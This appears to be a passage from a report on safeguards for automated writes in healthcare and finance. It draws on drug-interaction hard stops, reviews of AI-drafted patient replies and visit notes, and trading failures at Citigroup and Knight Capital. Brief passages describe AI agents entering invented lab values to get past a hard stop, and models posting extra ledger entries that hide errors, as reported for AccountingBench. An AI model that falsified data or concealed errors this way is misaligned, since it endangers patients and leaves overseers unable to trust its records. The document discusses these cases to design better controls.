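Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested whether ordering software could stop clinicians from prescribing the two together at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a new "nearly hard stop" alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. According to Penn Medicine, where Strom worked, the alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

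In the trial, a response counted as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the block and after 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine.

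At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given the desired response to about 26 of the 194 alerts instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 extra orders, with one known delay for every 21 of them. It is unclear whether the benefit justified the delays, because the main result concerns orders and not bleeding. The measure also counts giving up on an order that the patient needed as a desired response, so the 57.2% may include some of the delays.

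The interaction is real, and Strom called it one of the very few "that have been shown to matter". Even so, about 300 patients a year at the Penn hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A generally correct rule against combining two drugs can therefore be wrong for a particular patient.

Clinicians could get around the block, but its designers had deliberately made this slow to discourage it. A faster route would connect the clinician to someone who can judge the case and release the order within minutes. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes hard stops that let an order continue after a call to a pharmacist or a specialist. The Penn hospitals went on using a pharmacist's call for this pair of drugs.

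A call without a block is a weak safeguard, though. The control group had the pharmacist's call but no block, and 86.5% of its alerts did not produce the desired response. The two would probably work better together. The software would hold the order and call the pharmacist at once. If nobody answered within, say, 15 minutes and the patient couldn't wait, the first dose would go ahead and the pharmacist would review the order before the second. This would suit an interaction that becomes more dangerous over several doses, but not a drug that can kill in one. Strom and colleagues did not test this combination.

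A doctor whose order is blocked usually knows that the patient is still waiting, but an agent may move on to its next task, leaving nobody aware that the patient hasn't received the drug. Each blocked order should therefore create a task for a named person, with a deadline based on how urgently the patient needs treatment.

The review board at first refused to allow the trial because it was so sure the block would work that it considered giving the control group anything less unethical. A hospital that had installed the block on that reasoning and counted only prevented orders would have judged it a clear success. Hospitals that install such a block also need to count late and missed treatments from the first day.

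### What later reviews found about hard stops

A Yale review of 32 articles found that hard stops often change what clinicians do. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Hard stops did better than soft ones in three of the four studies that compared them directly. No study compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, which is the comparison hospitals most need after the Philadelphia trial.

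Some people found ways around the stops. At one hospital, software required cancer doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, and the doctors stopped using the note template. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the limit that triggered the stop. Many clinicians clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records. A hard stop can therefore lead people to enter wrong data in a chart, which can cause later checks that rely on it to approve writes they should refuse.

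An agent could get past a hard stop by entering a made-up value if it learns from an error message which value the software accepts. For example, if the stop requires a recent kidney test before it allows a drug, the agent could fill in a plausible result. The stop should read the result from the laboratory system instead of from a field that the agent can edit.

Of the ten studies that asked about users' experience, three found that users disliked the stops. Where staff accepted them, researchers credited involving users early and making changes quickly after complaints, and in one study they credited how rarely the stop appeared. Passive alerts, which don't interrupt the user, might avoid this problem, but the evidence for them is weaker. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that all its studies of passive alerts had positive results, but none was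 a randomised trial.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

Many health systems now use AI to draft replies to messages that patients send through a *patient portal*, a website or app linked to their medical record. A draft reaches the patient only if a clinician sends it, so the clinician's click is an approval gate.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this gate in a simulation. They asked 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a planted error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and blaming a stomach bug for a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication that needs emergency treatment.

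In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and on average physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited.

Those figures also show that physicians can edit a draft and still miss its error. If at least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine sent that draft unedited, at least four must have edited the message and left the error in. A hospital that tracks only the share of drafts sent unedited would count these four as careful reviewers.

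Nineteen of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance, and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use. Most of the drafts were fine, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have lowered the physicians' vigilance, much as a run of correct suggestions may have done in the mammography experiment.

The study had only twenty participants, and no real patient depended on the replies. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. It also doesn't measure the error rate of a current model, because the researchers chose which drafts contained errors. Still, it shows that a clinician's approval before sending can't be the only protection for a message about urgent symptoms.

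Software could catch two of the four errors by comparing drug names with a list and vaccine advice with the current guideline. In the other two, the draft did not tell the patient to get urgent care. For those cases, a separate screen could look for warning signs in the patient's message and send it to a nurse before anyone sees a draft. The screen wouldn't use the draft, so a reassuring reply couldn't influence it.

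### How much time the drafts save

The measured time savings from AI-drafted replies to patient messages are small, so they give a hospital little reason to accept risk. Researchers at New York University analysed more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians who used a draft replied about 20 seconds faster, a saving of 7%. Use of the drafts rose from 12% at the start to about 20%.

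Unused drafts also take time because they still appear on the screen. The researchers estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time a clinician spends reading the patient's message. They couldn't tell how often clinicians read drafts that they then ignored, but even brief reading could cancel the time saved. For example, if clinicians use 20 of every 100 drafts and save 20 seconds on each, spending five seconds on each of the other 80 would cancel the 400 seconds saved.

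An earlier study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, found longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which clinicians saved no measurable time but reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. That benefit may be worth having, but it also means that a clinician's sense of being helped is weak evidence of speed or accuracy.

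Figures on how often clinicians use drafts depend on what counts as use. In a Dutch hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 529 of 919 messages, or 58%. They used more than a tenth of the suggested text in only 227 of those replies, about a quarter of all messages.

The most detailed estimate of editing work comes from Dartmouth. Patient Care describes it as an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, but nearly all of those served as training data. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. They compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message and calculated

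*score* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

Here *precision* is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and *recall* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. If adding a sentence takes as much work as deleting one, the score estimates how much editing the draft saves. The best drafts had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43, so the clinician would delete four fifths of the draft and write more than half of the reply from scratch. Their average score was 0.26, a saving of about a quarter of the work.

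A reply written by another clinician scored only 0.24. Clinicians evidently answer the same message in different ways, so a low score doesn't mean a draft is wrong. The estimate may also be too pessimistic, since deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one. Nobody used these drafts with real patients, and the 0.26 comes from 100 partly synthetic messages.

The more worrying result for safety is that models asked far fewer questions than clinicians. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% for models without special prompting or training. 89% of these models' drafts offered a medical assessment, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. A model that answers when it should ask could easily mistake a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The reviewer then has to notice that a question is missing from a draft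 that reads like a complete answer. Seegmiller and colleagues reduced the gap by training models on examples built around these themes, but clinicians still asked more often.

Newer drafts are better in some respects. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, with drafts from two systems that a hospital managed itself. On 51 messages, clinicians rated the hospital's drafts as better and easier to edit. The gains were larger in completeness and empathy than in correctness, and some of the clinical advice still raised concerns. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice in a more complete and sympathetic draft.

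Together these results support generating fewer drafts. The New York researchers suggest drafting replies only to certain kinds of message, such as simple ones where clinicians are likely to use the draft. Questions about appointment times and clinic policies would be sensible candidates. When a patient reports a new symptom, a short list of questions to ask them would probably help the clinician more than a finished reply.

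### Visit notes written by AI

*Ambient scribes* are AI systems that listen to a medical visit and draft the note, which the clinician then edits and signs. These drafts are longer than message replies, and they affect more decisions because later clinicians rely on their medication lists and plans.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at UC Davis in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of the drafts for errors.

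| Finding | Share of the 356 drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18% |
| Contained something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something from the conversation by mistake | 9.3% |
| Contained an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it | 5.3% |
| Had no quality concerns | 68% |

One serious error was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned. Another draft wrongly told the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. If the 5.3% held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained a serious error before review. The true number could be higher, because physicians reviewed drafts of their own visits and could report only the errors they noticed. The error rate could also have fallen since, as the scribes may have improved over the past two years.

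The software company measured how much physicians changed 960 of the notes. In half of them, physicians changed no more than 9% of the words, and 14.9% of the 960 had no changes. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Light editing, like a high approval rate, doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the rated drafts had no quality concerns. But a physician who averages 1.9% over hundreds of notes should probably have some of them checked against the recordings.

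When clinicians do edit AI-drafted notes, they mostly change medical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes at UC Irvine. Tests and procedures featured in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30% and medication in 27%, while only 7% concerned style. One clinician changed "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, to 500 mg. The sample contained only edited notes, so it doesn't show how many faulty drafts clinicians signed unchanged.

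In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the same group interviewed 30 clinicians about why they edited the drafts. Some drafts had recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's, or included a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room. Others turned "possibly" into a firm diagnosis. The clinicians could fix these errors because they had been in the room, but a colleague signing the note on their behalf could not, since each statement is plausible and close to something that was said.

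A clinician who was in the room can still miss errors in the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes in a simulation where interpreters made 20 deliberate mistakes. The scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the note, including eight and ten of the ten that concerned something the patient had said. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language can't spot these. A second model that compares the note with the interpreter's words would also pass them, because the two match.

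There is good evidence that human review removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are particularly hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. In simulations, editing a draft took 4.5 minutes on average. At 20 visits a day, that adds up to an hour and a half, which a hospital should subtract from any time it expects to save.

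Some of the most dangerous errors are in fields that software can compare with other records. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also used video while taking simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, or 2%. Nine were dates of birth, which software could check against the patient's registration. Another was a prawn allergy, recorded as no known allergies. Software can flag that error if the chart already lists the allergy, but otherwise only the patient or the clinician can catch it.

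The safest arrangement is therefore to separate the narrative from the details that other people act on. A clinician can sign the narrative as a whole. New drugs, changed doses, allergies and orders should appear in a short list beside it, each with the moment in the recording that supports it, for the clinician to confirm one at a time. None of these studies tested such a list, but it would at least direct the few minutes of review towards the errors most likely to cause harm, before they enter the permanent chart and need a formal correction.

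### Utah's prescription renewals

A gate can also be temporary. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Politico reported at the time that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system would renew drugs in that class without prior review. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes some riskier groups, such as drugs for pain and ADHD.

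Reviewing by class is a better design than one test for everything, because a good record with cholesterol drugs is weak evidence of safety with blood thinners. The number of reviews is more debatable. If physicians find no errors in 250 renewals, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.2%, by the same formula used for probes after a breaker trips. That assumes they catch every error. If they catch only a third, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3.6%.

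Rare but serious errors would probably not appear. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is for a patient whose kidneys have recently started to fail, making the drug dangerous. The chance that 250 renewals include no such patient is 78%. The physicians could therefore approve every case correctly without learning how the system handles such a patient.

A few dozen invented patients with known problems, such as a new pregnancy, a recent hospital stay, or a second drug from another doctor, would test this more directly. The system should refuse or refer every one. After the first 250, it would need the same checks as the invoice agent: random samples, and a fresh review after each model change.

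Delaying a renewal can also harm a patient, who may run out of a drug that prevents a stroke while waiting for a physician. The pilot's results should include both the renewals that should not have gone through and the patients who went without their medicine because the system or a reviewer was too slow.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Human approval can involve very little review, as it did at the insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system compares the procedure on a medical claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims when the two don't match the company's list. A Cigna doctor then signs the denials. In 2023, ProPublica reported from internal company records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients'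 files.

Making 300,000 decisions at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, compared with 20,000 hours at the four minutes a reviewer spends on an invoice in the running example. The 1.2 seconds is an average, so a doctor may have looked closely at a few claims. But nobody can read a medical file in that time, so doctors must have made most of these decisions using only the software's match.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that uses no AI, that it speeds up payment for routine tests by automatically approving claims with the right codes, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. The timing of the review does distinguish PxDx from a blocked drug order, but the patient may still have to pay the bill or spend time on an appeal.

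The reply also doesn't explain what the doctor's signature adds. If a mismatch between two codes is enough to deny a claim, the company could issue the denial automatically, say so, and ask the clinic to correct the code. If the decision needs medical judgment, as many states require for denials on medical grounds, someone has to open the file. When a doctor signs after 1.2 seconds, the patient is led to believe that a doctor made a judgment that was actually made by software.

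Software can refuse a signature on a file that the reviewer hasn't opened, and it can log how long each file stayed open. Neither proves that the reviewer read the file, so planted errors remain the better test. The gate can also approve matching claims automatically and require an individual review for each medical denial.

### Hard stop, soft stop or signed draft

The choice of control for a clinical write depends mainly on whether a wrong write or a late one would do more harm, and on whether any patient could legitimately need what the rule forbids. The table applies these criteria to some common cases. It shows the controls a clinician faces, but the agent should face only hard stops.

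| Clinical write | Control | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| An order whose name or date of birth doesn't match the chart | Hard stop | Someone has to correct the identity first, because no patient benefits from another patient's order. |
| A single dose far above the usual maximum | Hard stop | A pharmacist can release it after a call. |
| Two drugs that interact seriously but that some patients need together | Soft stop | The clinician gives a reason, and a pharmacist calls before the second dose. |
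| A reply about clinic hours or an appointment | Signed draft | Office staff can compare it with the schedule and send it. |
| A reply about a new or worsening symptom | Signed draft | A nurse judges the urgency from the patient's message before anyone sees the draft. |
| A visit note | Signed draft | The clinician who saw the patient signs the narrative and confirms drugs, allergies and orders one by one. |
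| A renewal of a long-term drug | Signed draft at first | After enough correct renewals in that class, only a random sample goes to a physician. |

The table deliberately omits minor drug interactions. Clinicians override nearly all warnings about them, so the software can show the information beside the order without interrupting the clinician.

A hard stop also needs someone available to release it. If the pharmacist goes home at 10 p.m., no one can release a blocked high dose until morning, even for the rare patient who needs it. The hospital then has to pay for an on-call pharmacist or let a second doctor release the order overnight.

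## Finance: trading orders, payments and ledgers

In the best-documented control failures in finance, people entered the wrong thing and ordinary software carried it out. No AI agent made any of the four errors described below, but most of the lessons still apply to agents. A limit on order value works the same way whoever enters the order, and staff who overlook alerts about a trader's orders will probably overlook alerts about an agent's too.

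Recovery may be harder with an agent. In one of the cases, the trader who made the mistake was the first to notice it, after seeing a nonsensical number on another screen. A company can't count on an agent to catch its own mistake that way. An agent can also repeat an error much faster than a person, so the case most like an agent failure is Knight Capital, whose software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes.

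### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the company a total of £61.6 million over the resulting order. Each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order through every system.

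The order screen had one field for dollar value and another for units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth almost $7,700, so the software created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the total, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the screen showed the true value. A missing price should have stopped the order or at least left the field blank, but the check failed open and falsely reassured the trader.

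The order system then opened a window with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and overrode the warnings without reading the whole list. One of the warnings came from a $100 million soft limit on the whole basket, the limit most likely to reveal the mistake. But that warning was at the bottom of the list, and it didn't give the basket's value because of the missing price.

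The trader then had to confirm the remaining orders in a final window, which showed their total value as $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK". This was a weak approval gate because the person who made the mistake also approved the orders. A colleague who knew only that the order should be worth $58 million would have been more likely to notice the error.

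| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake. | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system cancelled some orders. | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected others because of missing data or closed markets. | 7 | $7bn |
| The rest went to an algorithm that sells gradually over the day. | 284 | $189bn |
| The trading system's own controls suspended most of these during the selling. | 242 | $163bn |
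| The algorithm sold some shares before the trader cancelled. | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The two regulators count hard blocks differently. The FCA writes that "two hard blocks" stopped $248 billion, referring to the order system's two limits for each stock, $2 billion and 200 million shares. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts the 65 alerts that those limits produced. The other 646 of the 711 alerts were soft warnings. The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders. Seven orders may have exceeded both limits, which would explain why there were more alerts than cancelled orders, although neither notice confirms this. The $255 billion that the FCA describes as blocked is the $248 billion plus the $7 billion that the trading system rejected.

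### The limit that New York had and London didn't

The order system in London had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. The company's New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but nobody had extended it to London. That limit would have cancelled the entire order before any of it reached the market.

The limits on individual stocks were a poor substitute. The intended order averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the $2 billion limit was about 12,000 times that amount, too high to catch an ordinary mistake. The wrong orders averaged $1.3 billion each, still below the limit, so most of them passed. The invoice agent's breaker avoids this problem because it also tracks the total value of the postings.

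London had a hard block on orders that were too large compared with a stock's usual daily trading, but it applied only to orders sent straight to the market. The trader's basket went through the algorithm, where exceeding the same limit triggered only a soft warning. Similarly, Railway's 48-hour delay did not cover the route used at PocketOS.

Within two weeks, the company added the $4 billion limit in London, extended the daily-trading block to orders that go through the algorithm, and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The new basket limit is still almost 70 times the order the trader wanted. A hard stop has to allow the largest legitimate order, so it catches only extreme errors. Stopping a $580 million order, ten times the intended value, would still depend on the trader reading the soft warning.

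### Alerts that reached the wrong desk

The company also had staff assigned to watch orders as they traded. Within six seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally read them was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't raise the alarm. When share prices fell, that desk called other traders and searched the news for the cause, even though the alerts were on its own monitoring system.

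A separate risk team used software that filtered out nearly all the alerts about the order. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

The trader noticed the error at 9:07, when a risk screen that should have shown a position of plus $1.075 billion showed minus $800 million and the number was still falling. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10, about 14 minutes after placing it. By then one European share index had briefly fallen by just over 4%, and the company ultimately lost $48 million.

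The loss could have been far greater if the algorithm had tried to sell everything at once. Because it spread the sales over the day, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled. A company can similarly release an agent's writes gradually, which gives people time to find an error while most writes are still queued.

Some of the automatic controls worked, but one was too loose. It suspended trading in a stock if the price moved by more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. A temporary change to a threshold should revert on a set date unless someone renews it.

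### Earlier signs of trouble

The Prudential Regulation Authority also describes four years of warnings before the $444 billion order. In November 2020, a trader at the company dismissed a warning that turned out to matter. The trader explained that such pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data, which looks like alert fatigue. The same year, internal auditors found that parts of the business were not monitoring how traders overrode soft limits. Counting the overrides might have shown that the warnings had little effect.

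Traders could also change some of their own limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they made about 985 changes to a limit on the value of automatic price quotes without the required approval. Only 31 of these raised the limit, and the traders didn't know they needed permission. But a limit offers little protection if the people it restrains can change it. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a law firm's reading of the two notices, suggests using system permissions to prevent such changes. System permissions should likewise prevent an agent from changing the settings of its own checks and breaker.

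In May 2021, an exchange noticed that the company was sending about 600 orders a second for one stock. By the time staff stopped the orders, the system had generated more than a million. Engineers had earlier switched off some checks that another system already performed. Because of a bug, this also disabled the control against duplicate orders and the checks on volume and price. Monitoring staff received no alert because the disabled control would have sent it. A deliberately wrong test order, like the test postings for the invoice check, would have revealed the problem.

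The company had tested each system separately but had not tested an order's path through all of them. An end-to-end test might have revealed that a basket could pass every single-stock limit and still be thousands of times too large.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update caused the American broker Knight Capital to lose more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the causes.

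Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Before 1 August, a technician installing new code for the router missed one of its eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003. On the missed server, the setting still activated that function.

The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares without testing whether the function still worked. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The exchange treated each trade as valid, so a breaker that counted technical errors wouldn't have tripped.

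Knight could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the old function, but nobody acted on them in time. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody was assigned to handle them, so better reviewers wouldn't have solved the problem. A message that reports an unexpected state in production needs a named recipient and a deadline, and the system should stop if nobody responds.

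Knight also had a position limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. Knight's main risk screen didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account but couldn't quickly work out where it came from.

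Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old function then started on those servers too, and the losses grew. Staff should usually halt the writes before they investigate, because the first repair may be wrong. Rolling back is safe only if someone has tested the previous version with the current settings.

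Several controls could have limited the loss. A second technician might have noticed the missed server. A program that compared the router's outgoing orders with the customers' original requests would have detected the excess almost immediately. Linking the $2 million limit to the router would have stopped its orders automatically, even if nobody understood the cause. The equivalent check for the invoice agent is to compare the number of postings with the number of invoices received. If the agent has made 300 postings from 212 invoices, the breaker can trip without a check of whether any individual posting is correct.

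### Three people and the Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan in full.

The trial court's 2021 judgment describes how the payment passed a control that required three people. A contractor entered it, another contractor checked it and a Citibank manager approved it. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to enter an internal account number in three fields. They filled in only one, and all three people believed this was enough.

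The number of reviewers was therefore a poor measure of protection. All three shared a wrong belief about how the software worked, much as language models can share the same mistakes, and a fourth reviewer with that belief would have approved the payment too.

The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show how much. Since $7.8 million in interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning gave the reviewers no reason to stop. A better screen would have shown the total about to go out beside the interest due. A hard stop could have blocked any payment larger than the interest due unless someone recorded that Revlon was repaying the loan.

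Citibank discovered the mistake the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. The trial court let them keep it. Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that an appeals court reversed this decision. The debt wasn't yet due, and the court held that such a surprising repayment should have alerted the lenders to a possible mistake. According to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), Citibank settled with all ten lenders in December 2022, more than two years after the payment. An organisation shouldn't classify a payment as reversible just because it has a legal right to recover the money, since enforcing that right may take years.

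### An $81 trillion credit that cost nothing

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (2025) reports that the error began when a screen for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments, totaling $280, to an account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system.

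Citi's technology team told an employee to enter the payments by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but didn't. A second employee, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it, also missed the error. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the transaction posted. The bank reversed the transaction several hours later.

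Citigroup didn't confirm the amount. It told Estrada that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts, that a payment of this size could not have gone out, and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. This explanation seems plausible for $81 trillion, which is far more than any bank owns, but it is less reassuring for smaller errors, which could look like normal payments. Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year.

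An empty amount field would have prevented this mistake. So would an upper limit, since no legitimate customer credit comes near a trillion dollars. The software could also have compared the new entry with the original $280 instruction, which it already held. That comparison would catch smaller errors too, such as $2,800 instead of $280.

This was by far the largest of the four errors by face value, but it did the least harm. The wrong entry stayed inside the bank, where a compensating entry could cancel it. Citigroup's $1.4 billion of share sales cost $48 million because other people had bought the shares. The third employee found the $81 trillion error by checking the balances, which were separate from the screen where the others had missed it. An agent that can post extra entries to make balances match, as some models did in AccountingBench, could hide this kind of evidence.

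The case also shows that false alarms do harm beyond the time spent reviewing them. When a check blocks a correct payment, the payment often goes through by a less familiar route with fewer automatic checks. Staff should be able to release it through the normal system, with the amount and account number unchanged.

### Rules on trading limits and kill switches

Financial regulators already require many of the controls that Knight and Citigroup lacked. In the United States, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. As the SEC explains in the Knight order, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block

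- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, one at a time or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's certificate was defective because it confirmed only that the company had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

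The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt its router when it behaved abnormally, but the requirements in the Knight order don't include a kill switch (a control that halts trading at once) by name. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, advises other brokers to consider whether their controls are adequate in light of the order.

The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, require investment firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Firms must also limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, a circuit breaker much like the invoice agent's must disable the algorithm until a designated person turns it back on.

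The EU standards also require real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. Citigroup's trading system produced its 284 alerts about that quickly, but nobody acted on them. A time limit on alerts should therefore come with a time limit on the response. For example, the breaker could trip automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert about an agent within two minutes.

Under the EU standards, a firm may submit an order that its own limits have blocked only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This is stricter than the soft stop at Citigroup, where the trader overrode 646 warnings with one click. It also lets the firm submit a legitimate but unusual order without raising the limit for everyone.

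These rules concern orders sent to markets, where an error can harm other investors within seconds. Linklaters also identifies four hard limits that the British regulators now expect: the value of a basket, the value of an order in one stock, the size of an order compared with normal daily trading, and the price. The rules don't cover an agent that posts supplier invoices, but a company could adopt most of the same controls. Its kill switch should cancel writes already queued as well as block new ones.

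### How financial regulators approach AI agents

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI agents instead of writing new ones. For example, an American broker must keep its orders within the market access limits whether the orders come from a trader, a fixed algorithm or a language model.

FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that an AI agent might act without human approval or go beyond the authority its user intended, and that the agent's many steps might be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to place human review, how to record what agents do and how to restrict their actions. The report imposes no new duties and doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer should catch.

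Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan new rules specifically for AI. It relies on firms' existing duties to customers and on a regime that makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach and asked for clearer guidance. Naming a responsible manager helps ensure that someone has the authority to stop an agent, but Citigroup's monitoring failure shows that it doesn't ensure anyone is watching when the agent goes wrong.

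Banks also have long experience of supervising models that estimate credit losses or market risks. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model, are independent enough to criticise it and have enough influence to get it changed. Effective challenge is useful for the checks on an agent as well as for the agent itself, since the people who built a check may not see its flaws. But a review before launch can't replace limits on what the agent's credentials allow, because an agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas a loss estimate has no effect until someone uses it.

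In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, three quarters of financial firms were using AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so that share may now be higher.

### False alarms in anti-money-laundering checks

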